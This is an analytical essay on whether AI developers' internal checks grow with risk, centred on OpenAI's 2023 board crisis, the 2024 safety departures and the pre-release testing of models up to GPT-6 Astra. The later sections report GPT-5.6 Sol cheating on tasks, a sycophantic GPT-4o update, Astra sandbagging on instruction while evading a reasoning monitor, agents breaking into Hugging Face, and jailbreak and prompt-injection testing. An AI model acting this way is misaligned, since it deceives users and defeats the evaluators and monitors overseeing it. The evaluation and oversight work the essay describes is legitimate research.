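WilmerHale's best-known conclusion is that the board acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means that the directors were free to keep or dismiss Altman. Few kinds of conduct short of a crime would force a board to remove a chief executive. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) took the conclusion to mean that the board should not have fired him, which is a stronger claim than the wording supports.

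Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, oversaw the review. Both had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, so a harsh verdict on him would have called into question the deal that gave them their seats. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI never published the full report. As Gerut noted, the summary does not explain what caused the loss of trust. For the next two years, most of what the public learned about the causes came from interviews, journalists and Musk's lawsuit.

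### Why the removal did not last

Money was one reason. OpenAI was a private company, so its employees could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. In November 2023 they were waiting for a tender offer, in which investors would buy their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt when it was in its final stages and might have closed as early as the following month, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*.

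Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading the purchase, was also leading the investors trying to get Altman back. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale would go ahead after all once he returned. It was later completed at the same valuation, according to Gulf News.

It is hard to tell how many people signed the letter because of their shares. Sutskever owned some but said he was not worried about losing them, and he testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Others may have liked Altman, feared for their projects or followed their colleagues. The Irish Times reported that over the weekend staff had pressed Sutskever to switch, and once nearly everyone had signed, refusing must have been uncomfortable. But the sale gave most employees a reason to want the old management back quickly, whatever else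 they thought. OpenAI had protected its independent directors from financial pressure by giving them no shares, but its employees had no such protection, and the directors would have had little left to govern without them.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign believable. Normally hundreds of people cannot all resign at once because they would have to find new jobs, but Microsoft had promised to hire them all, and rivals were recruiting too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he would back Altman whether Altman worked at OpenAI or Microsoft.

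The offer also weakened the safety argument for holding out. If the staff had left, OpenAI's nonprofit board would have controlled a company with few employees, and much of the research it was supposed to oversee could have continued at Microsoft, where the board had no authority.

The directors' silence probably did as much damage as either. The employees complained in their letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprinted, that the directors had never provided written evidence despite many requests. At one meeting, Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes. McCauley testified that she and other directors meanwhile heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Since employees otherwise had only the board's single sentence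 about candor and Lightcap's assurance that safety was not the problem, it is not surprising that they believed the people they knew.

Nobody has fully explained why the directors said so little. Sutskever had sent his document by a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and he had kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear. Naming the incidents might also have exposed Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence and was by then running the company. Toner later said that a company lawyer had used an "intimidation" tactic against her, according to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. These are reasons for caution, but the board could not defend its decision while withholding the evidence behind it.

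The directors also misjudged how the staff would react. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The board might have kept more support if it had quietly prepared Microsoft and the senior executives, but Altman would then have had more time to organize against it.

An exchange between executives and the directors turned the staff further against the board. The executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. The employees quoted her remark in their letter as proof that the board was unfit. Her view is defensible for a director of a nonprofit whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity, since anyone can always defeat a board that will never accept the loss of the company by threatening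 that loss. But nobody had shown the staff any danger that could justify losing the company. Although Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, he thought that destroying OpenAI in November 2023 would definitely have been inconsistent with its mission.

### How the case scores

The board took the strongest step on the scale of force, but its decision lasted five days. A few lesser changes lasted longer. Altman was without a board seat for less than four months, and in March 2024 the new board announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. None of this resolved the old directors' main concern, because the chief executive they didn't trust was running the company again.

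The employees had more effect than the board. About 97% of them signed a letter threatening to resign, which is one of the most forceful things staff can do together, and they got Altman back. But they used that force against the board, which was itself an internal check. They also took much less personal risk than most whistleblowers, because they had a job offer and almost all of their colleagues had signed too.

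This doesn't show that OpenAI's staff would oppose a board trying to stop a dangerous model. Their chief operating officer had told them that safety was not the issue, and nobody had given them evidence that it was. They were choosing between a popular chief executive and directors who would not explain their decision. If the board had shown them test results suggesting that a new model could help someone kill thousands of people, some of the 747 would surely have hesitated, though there is no way to know how many.

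### Proof that boards act, or that acting is futile

The crisis gives some support to the hypothesis that internal checks strengthen as the stakes rise. Four directors removed one of the most celebrated executives in technology, against the wishes of investors and during an $86 billion share sale, over a pattern of small deceptions that had not yet hurt anyone. They would presumably have been at least as willing to act over a grave danger, and they would have had a better case to put to the staff.

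Of the four directors who voted for the removal, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". The new directors also know what happened to their predecessors. A director considering a confrontation with management can now expect a staff revolt, a rival job offer and public humiliation. OpenAI employees also hold far more valuable shares than they did then.

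In a 2024 article for the Economist, Toner and McCauley argued that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, and that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Farrow thinks the old board handled its strategy badly, but he also thinks Altman's return helped spread the idea that the board's kind of caution had no place in a race with so much money at stake.

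The pessimists are right about the commercial pressure, which a better-run board would also have faced, but they may be generalizing too far from one dismissal that was handled unusually badly. A later board could give its reasons, collect firsthand evidence and warn its allies. It could also take a milder step than removing Altman, which threatened the whole company at once. Delaying a model leaves the chief executive in place and gives employees much less reason to walk out. Zico Kolter has testified that OpenAI's safety committee has delayed models many times, which suggests that a board can do this without setting off another revolt, at least when the delay is short.

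## Departures from OpenAI and the right-to-warn letter, 2024

Ilya Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI after the board crisis, although he did not formally leave until May 2024, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Jan Leike, who had led the company's Superalignment team with him, resigned the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

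OpenAI had created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control an AI system smarter than all humans combined. The company warned at the time that such a system might try to kill or enslave people, and said it did not know how to control one. The team did research and did not approve releases, but Sutskever was senior enough to argue its case to other executives. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had similar influence.

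### The promised computing power

When OpenAI announced the team, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Keeping this promise would cost much more than publishing a report on time, because computing power was the company's main expense, as Lawfare pointed out.

About six people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Mira Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, was one of the executives involved.

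The promise was also vague. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until 2026 without clearly breaking the promise, but that reading became hard to defend once OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year.

Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Five of Kahn's sources said the computing shortage got worse after the board crisis, while another said it had existed from the start. If the five are right, executives may have been punishing Sutskever's team, or the team may have lost its best advocate.

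Altman and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", which is close to stating the hopeful hypothesis as company policy. They wanted to put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the change. Some of the team's members continued similar research elsewhere in the company. Lawfare argued that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI's executives had not kept their promise, but Lawfare's explanation goes too far, since executives can take a risk seriously and still disagree about which research would reduce it.

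OpenAI has since committed a large amount of computing power to a different kind of safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* covers the monitoring the company expanded in 2026. The match with the earlier 20% figure is a coincidence, and the computing power is used to monitor existing models, an approach Altman and Brockman had said they preferred.

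### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI paid its employees partly in shares that vested, or became theirs, over time. For many, these shares were worth far more than their salary. When employees left, OpenAI sent them a separation agreement that banned them for life from criticizing the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it, according to *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), which made the terms public on May 17.

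People who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticized the company, could lose all their vested shares. The paperwork allowed 60 days to sign, but OpenAI gave people only seven in two cases that Vox examined. After one former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, the company warned him that he could instead be shut out of future share sales, which might have left him with shares he could never sell. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called the threat to vested shares "egregious and unusual".

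Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, quit OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticize the company. He believed refusing would cost him his shares, which he estimated at about 85% or more of his family's net worth, so he was risking far more than most of the whistleblowers in the workplace surveys.

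On May 18, the day after Piper's report, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and was already changing the paperwork. Four days later Vox published leaked documents, including incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company broad power to take back shares. His signature makes his denial harder to accept, but it does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely.

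On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. This appeared to mean that Kokotajlo would keep his shares after all. OpenAI also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release did not cover agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee.

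### The right-to-warn letter

Less than two weeks later, on June 4, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to let their staff speak about risks. Five current and eight former employees signed, 11 of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Seven months earlier, 747 OpenAI employees had signed the letter to bring Altman back.

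The signers made four demands:

1. Companies should not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested shares.
2. They should provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. They should support a culture of open criticism, in which employees can also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
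4. They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth demand went furthest, but the signers accepted that employees should first go through an adequate anonymous process once one existed. William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, said the four demands came about because of the exit agreements and because OpenAI had fired his colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly for leaking, according to Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024).

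The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated. Legal protection therefore did not increase with the danger, and an employee who warned about weak safeguards might have none, however many lives were at stake. (Some laws passed since then do cover warnings about catastrophic risk.)

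OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial. The company already had an anonymous hotline, but the signers wanted a process for also raising concerns with regulators and independent experts.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July it emerged that whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, this time alleging that OpenAI had broken existing rules. In a letter to the SEC's chair dated July 1, they wrote that OpenAI's agreements required employees both to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up government whistleblower rewards, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024).

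The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had a copy of the letter, wrote to Altman on August 1. He asked for the revised agreements, records of any employee requests to speak to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations since 2023, all by August 15 (Grassley, 2024).

Employees worried about catastrophe got around the problem that the signers of the June letter had described, but only by basing their complaint on a possible violation in their employment contracts rather than on how OpenAI handled its models. Even a complete victory at the SEC would have made it easier to warn about a dangerous model without requiring anyone to act on the warning.

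### Objecting to a general drift

Leike explained that he resigned because he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities for quite some time" and they had finally reached a breaking point. He did not mention a secret and dangerous project, though some people guessed when he and Sutskever resigned that they were protesting against one. Kokotajlo had started thinking about leaving before the board crisis, and he described his colleagues' departures as "people sort of individually giving up" in an interview with Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024).

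Critics noted that the signers' warning lacked a specific danger. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found only one concrete complaint in Kokotajlo's interview with the New York Times, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signers gave so little detail, but complained that the harms from chatbots had so far been more funny than terrifying. That argument would be harder to make after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

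Later testimony also makes the old board's complaint about Bing look more reasonable. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024 after it disbanded her team, testified in the Musk trial that Microsoft had used GPT-4 in India through Bing without approval. According to NeuronFeed, she thought the model posed minimal risk but said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Like the directors who removed Altman, she objected to a minor lapse because of what it might lead to.

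Most of the public criticism was about where OpenAI was heading. But employees also complained that the company had hurried the safety testing of its model GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, and this prompted several of them to speak out, according to a Washington Post report that Grassley cited.

The departures therefore provide little evidence about how employees would react to a decision they thought could kill thousands of people. Some gave up a great deal before they faced any such decision, which suggests that they would have resisted one strongly if they had still been there. Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August 2024, though Goldman noted that other staff still worked on the safety of existing models. Even so, the departures fit Casal and Bogui's finding that people who expect serious wrongdoing and retaliation are more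 inclined to leave.

### Departures without explanations

Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman lists eight researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman, but does not give their reasons. Kokotajlo suspected that many shared his concerns but could not speak for all of them. If the roughly 14 people who left included Kokotajlo, Leike and Saunders, and nobody else's motives are known, anywhere from about a fifth to all of them could have left over safety.

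OpenAI's exit agreements made it harder for outsiders to learn why employees had left. Departing employees could not even mention the agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who stayed silent was satisfied or afraid of losing millions of dollars. Saunders left in February and declined to say why, so a March count of protest resignations would have left him out. By June he was saying publicly that he had lost confidence in the company's ability to handle the risks of AI.

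In his farewell message, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Two years later he confirmed under oath that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", as Click2Houston (2026) reported. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since he could have distrusted Altman and still had faith in the company, but the farewell message gave no hint of the accusation. He also had a lot to lose by criticizing OpenAI. In 2026 he estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News.

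A history based only on people who explained why they left will miss some objections and give too much weight to employees who had unusually strong convictions or enough money to take the risk. Treating every unexplained departure as a protest would be just as misleading, because AI researchers also leave for better offers or new projects. The agreements were not the only cause of silence. Few former employees spoke up even after OpenAI released them from those terms, and most people are reluctant to criticize a former employer in public.

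### What the objectors changed

| Action in 2024 | What followed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Leike resign, mid-May | OpenAI disbands Superalignment and, on May 28, announces a Safety and Security Committee | Altman's control of the company; the unmet promise of computing power |
| Kokotajlo refuses to sign in April; Vox reports the terms on May 17 and 22 | OpenAI drops the ban on criticism and the threat to vested shares on May 23 | Mutual agreements and ordinary confidentiality duties |
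| Thirteen people publish the right-to-warn letter, June 4 | OpenAI endorses debate in general terms | OpenAI's reply contains no commitment to the four demands |
| Whistleblowers write to the SEC, July 1 | Grassley questions Altman on August 1 | The SEC does not confirm that it has a complaint |

OpenAI changed the exit agreements within a week of the first report. Altman said a change was already under way, but the company released its former employees only after the leaks. This concession required little of OpenAI, since by its own account it had never taken anyone's shares, and it did not have to delay a product. Current employees also had a personal reason to be angry, because the same terms threatened their shares. Giving the Superalignment team its computing power would have meant taking it from other projects, and Leike's resignation did not lead OpenAI to do that.

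The committee may have mattered more for decisions about models. At first it could only make recommendations, and VentureBeat described it as OpenAI's attempt to meet safety concerns "on its own terms", with many of the company's directors as members. On September 16, 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Kolter, with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Kolter has testified that the committee has delayed models many times, so if OpenAI created it because of the 2024 departures, it is the most likely way for them to have affected a release.

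## How much review AI models of different risk received before release

Outsiders cannot see most of what OpenAI's safety committee does, including the delays Kolter described in court, but they can see some of the testing that models go through before release. If internal checks strengthen as the stakes rise, the most dangerous models should get the strictest review.

Developers do not publish an overall measure of review intensity, the effort they spend examining a model before release. Outsiders have to estimate it from several indicators, all of which can be misleading: how long testing took, which tests the company ran, what outside testers could access, who approved the release, and whether a safety report came out at launch.

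### What outsiders can measure

Testing time, which seems to be the simplest measure of review, doesn't show how many people did the testing. In July 2026 OpenAI released three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol was the most capable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private companies spent more than a month attacking the safeguards, from June 3 until shortly before the general release on July 9. But OpenAI began a limited preview on June 26 (*Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026), so only the first 23 days of testing came before any customer had the models.

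The number of tests can be a poor measure of how much review a model received. OpenAI ran six sets of in-house cybersecurity tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and six on GPT-6 Astra, a more dangerous model released eight weeks later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had replaced three of the original six in between, two of them because recent models scored too high for the results to be informative. The count also leaves out work in which experts supervised Astra while it attacked real software.

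The reported computing power also can't be used to tell whether OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 or Astra harder. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search GPT-5.6 automatically for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. It had already reported that figure when the preview began, so the figure doesn't cover any later testing. The company reported 200,000 hours for Astra, but this covers only part of the work, and newer attack methods accomplish more per hour.

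Outside testers have less reason than employees to want a release to go ahead, but the value of their review depends heavily on what the company lets them examine and publish. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its filters for dangerous biology so the nonprofit could see what the model could do. METR (2026), a research organization that measures how well AI models work on their own, received both the final version of Sol and a version without the usual restrictions, along with the model's unedited reasoning.

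In return, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement and let OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve its report. The informal understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

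METR also struggled to get a clear answer about Sol, despite good access. Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that Sol could complete tasks that take a person about 11 hours half of the time. Counting cheating as success raised that task length to more than 270 hours. METR trusted neither estimate. It judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research, but based this partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, so its assessment was not fully independent.

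The level of sign-off differed little between the releases. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6, Astra and the cheaper GPT-6 models all went through the Safety Advisory Group and then company leadership. Leaders may have thought much harder about Astra, but the description of the process doesn't show whether they did.

A safety report, which OpenAI calls a system card, is most useful if it comes out at launch, when people can still object. OpenAI published Astra's card on launch day, September 3, with a summary in its *Safety overview* (2026), but the card still needed changes that matter to readers. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the card's warnings about the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and does not deceive people. It later corrected some health scores too.

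The length of a report partly reflects the company's reporting habits. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on that model's card, Zvi calls the card "a light read" and notes that Anthropic's cards include much that OpenAI's leave out. A company can also fill many pages with easy tests.

Developers sometimes publish a model's report late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google did not publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro until weeks after people could start using the model. These lapses in openness make it harder to rule out a light review, but they don't prove that either company skipped its tests.

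### OpenAI's releases by level of risk

The table covers only OpenAI because developers define their risk levels differently. It lists the highest level first. A dash means the information is missing, though tests may still have been done.

| Release | Risk level | Known testing time | Outside testers | Sign-off | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology | Three days for Apollo Research | Apollo Research, Gray Swan, Irregular, SecureBio, UK AI Security Institute, four private companies | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | Launch day |
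| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | High in both | More than a month for four private companies | Apollo Research, Irregular, METR, SecureBio, UK AI Security Institute, four private companies | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | At preview and at launch |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, July 2026 | High in both | — | Named testers evaluated Sol | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | At preview and at launch |
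| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | High in both | — | None reported | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | Launch day, as an appendix |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | High in cybersecurity | — | UK AI Security Institute | — | — |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Medium, a level OpenAI has since dropped | About a week for the gravest dangers | — | — | August 2024 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None published | — | — | — | None |
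| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None published | — | None mentioned | — | None; an explanation a week later |

OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic dangers into one week before the launch, according to the Washington Post. The hurried testing upset employees. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. A week may be enough for a model of moderate risk, but OpenAI set the launch date before the tests had shown how risky the model was.

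Read from bottom to top, the table suggests that riskier models get more review. Two of the releases show what that review consisted of.

### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened. Besides complimenting users, the model fueled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behavior could raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

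OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for the kinds of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like answers that agree with them. The company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, and experienced staff spent time talking to it. The company also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly checked whether the model might help malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users to compare their reactions. None of the launch tests measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI used its tests for severe dangers and its outside red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to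 find weaknesses, only for possible frontier models and risky new products.

Some of the staff who tried the model said it "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, but none of them named flattery as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test scores because of a few people's impressions, and it released the update mainly because users in the A/B test liked it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers.

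By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

An internal check produced a warning in this case, but a weak one, and OpenAI kept to its decision until the public had used the model. It is easy to judge the company too harshly in hindsight, because testers probably feel that many new models are slightly off, and OpenAI has not said how often such feelings turn out to be wrong. Still, it described the launch as "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over behavior problems even when the only evidence is people's judgment.

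OpenAI also said that hands-on testing had always counted for more in red-teaming and high-level safety checks. If so, the same testers would have had more influence over a model that might help someone build a weapon, as the hopeful hypothesis predicts. The update can't confirm this because nobody suspected it of posing that danger. It does show that a risk level covers only the dangers a company has chosen to track. OpenAI had not chosen to track flattery, so an update that reached a huge number of people got a fairly light review.

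### The testing of GPT-6 Astra

Astra received far more review, starting before OpenAI's employees could use it widely. The company introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. In the earlier examples, most of the review came shortly before release, when a company already has a product to sell. A check before internal use can catch a dangerous model sooner.

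In long in-house exercises, experts told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. The browser exercise took 29 hours, plus another 12 on a better-protected version. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks to see how often Astra would overstep its instructions. OpenAI built several of the alignment tests after training had finished, so Astra could not have learned to pass them.

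Several outside organizations examined the model as well:

- Irregular, a security company, ran three sets of hacking challenges, the largest with 226 tasks.
- SecureBio tested versions with and without restrictions on dangerous biology.
- Gray Swan, which tests AI models' resistance to attack, tried 1,810 ways of slipping malicious instructions into material that Astra would read.
- Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and could see which layer of the safeguards had stopped them.
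- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days, including two with fast access to Astra's reasoning.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body known as AISI, tested whether Astra would exceed its instructions and how easily people could monitor it.

Although the list of testers is long, two of them said they needed more time. Apollo thought its results were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, partly because the testing window was short and the model often remarked that it was in a test. AISI said that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on monitoring. It also could not finish its tests of Astra as an agent, which would have mattered because people use the model mainly to carry out long tasks.

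On September 28, 25 days after Astra's release, AISI published its own article about the model's behavior in simulated attacks. OpenAI had already summarized the institute's findings in the system card, but when it published that summary, AISI was still running experiments to find out whether Astra misbehaved only when it believed the setting was fake.

### Higher risk, later date or newer abilities

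Astra is both the riskiest model in the table and one of the latest. Developers generally publish more about their testing than they did in 2024, and they have better testing tools. The rising trend could therefore come from the passage of time alone, not from risk. Outside evaluators had deep access even before the Critical models. METR had full access to GPT-5's reasoning in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on simulated cyberattacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

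A fairer comparison uses models released at about the same time. On September 22, 19 days after Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that it rated High in cybersecurity and biology. It reported no outside testing of either model, ran five sets of in-house cybersecurity tests on them, and did not repeat the long expert exercises. The difference in release dates can't explain a gap this large, so the comparison supports the idea that riskier models get more review. Some of the gap may reflect less detailed reporting rather than less review, because OpenAI described the cheaper models in an appendix to Astra's card.

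Risk level does not fully explain how much review a model received. All three GPT-6 models have the same biology rating, but SecureBio tested only Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol also have the same ratings, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, had five named outside evaluators. If either release date or risk level determined the amount of review, GPT-6 Sol should have had at least as much.

Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were also each the most capable model OpenAI had widely released at the time, while GPT-6 Sol performed about as well in cybersecurity as the model it followed. OpenAI seems to save its heaviest review for models with new abilities. This makes sense if outside testers are scarce, because a model that can do nothing new adds little danger. It is also a kind of check that depends on the stakes. But the commercial stakes are highest for these models too, so the same pattern would appear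 if OpenAI were mainly afraid of an embarrassing launch.

Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra comes closest to testing what the Critical level adds. In-house review clearly grew, and the best example is the alignment evaluation before internal use, but it is not clear that outside review grew too. METR evaluated Sol, but OpenAI reports no METR evaluation of Astra. AISI also tested Sol's hacking ability and tried to break its safeguards, but OpenAI lists neither exercise for Astra, which has the more dangerous hacking skills. AISI may have done work that OpenAI did not include. The institute was also tightening the security of its own test systems around then, which could have limited what it ran.

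The missing safeguard test is unfortunate because AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 found universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one that AISI reported and then released the models, although AISI expected more testing to find similar flaws. OpenAI argued that a serious attack takes many successful steps and that its other defenses would interrupt them.

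OpenAI released GPT-5.6 despite testers' doubts, as it had with the GPT-4o update in April 2025. This time, the testers got changes made before launch, and OpenAI published their warning. They had more influence than the staff who disliked the GPT-4o update, though there is no sign that they changed the decision to release.

### Who gets the deeper review

A developer has to guess how dangerous a model is before deciding how thoroughly to test it. If the guess comes from a light review, a dangerous model could get a low risk rating and never be given the tests that would have corrected it. OpenAI skipped the severe-harm tests for its April 2025 update in roughly this way, since it ran those tests only on models it already thought might be at the frontier.

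More recently, OpenAI did not run its Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna because the model had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests. The High tests measure whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work well enough to help a novice. The Critical tests measure how well it can predict the behavior of proteins and viruses, as a rough guide to whether it could help an expert create a new threat.

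This shortcut works only if a model that is worse at troubleshooting is also worse at design. OpenAI's results give some reason to doubt that. GPT-6 Sol is generally less capable than Astra, but it scored higher on two of the four Critical tests. The differences were tiny and may be due to chance, but they suggest that general ability is an unreliable guide to these skills.

Refusals can also lower a model's score. Astra refused so many questions on one High test that it scored 63%, under the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score was 90%. For Luna, OpenAI published one score per test without saying whether it had made the same adjustment, and it noted elsewhere that Luna may refuse legitimate requests too often. If Luna's scores are unadjusted, refusals could be part of the reason it did not undergo the deeper tests.

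The shortcut was probably harmless in Luna's case. GPT-5.6 Sol was below every Critical threshold in biology, and far below on two of the four tests, so the weaker Luna was unlikely to cross one. OpenAI used similar reasoning in July, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for Critical hacking ability and applied the result to Terra and Luna, which are also weaker than Sol. It is reasonable to test the strongest model in a family thoroughly and assume the others are less capable.

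The greater danger is a new frontier model that looks weaker than it is. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. Astra was following instructions, which is very different from choosing to deceive its developer. But if a future model did choose to, a light first review would be the easiest to fool, and the resulting low rating would exempt the model from a more thorough review.

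Developers can reduce the problem by assuming a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise. OpenAI does some of this. It treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, although further laboratory studies might change that, and it tightened security once it thought Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity. These precautions still depend on someone suspecting that a model is dangerous. A company could estimate how often it misses a dangerous model by occasionally giving a low-rated model the full review, including outside testers and enough time for them to finish.

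## OpenAI's Critical threshold and training pauses, 2026

GPT-6 Astra received OpenAI's most extensive internal review, but the company's Critical threshold also triggers a pause, so building a model at that level required more than testing. This case is the closest to a direct test of what a developer does when it reaches a pause trigger, though the result depends heavily on what counts as stopping.

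### The rule for a Critical model

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

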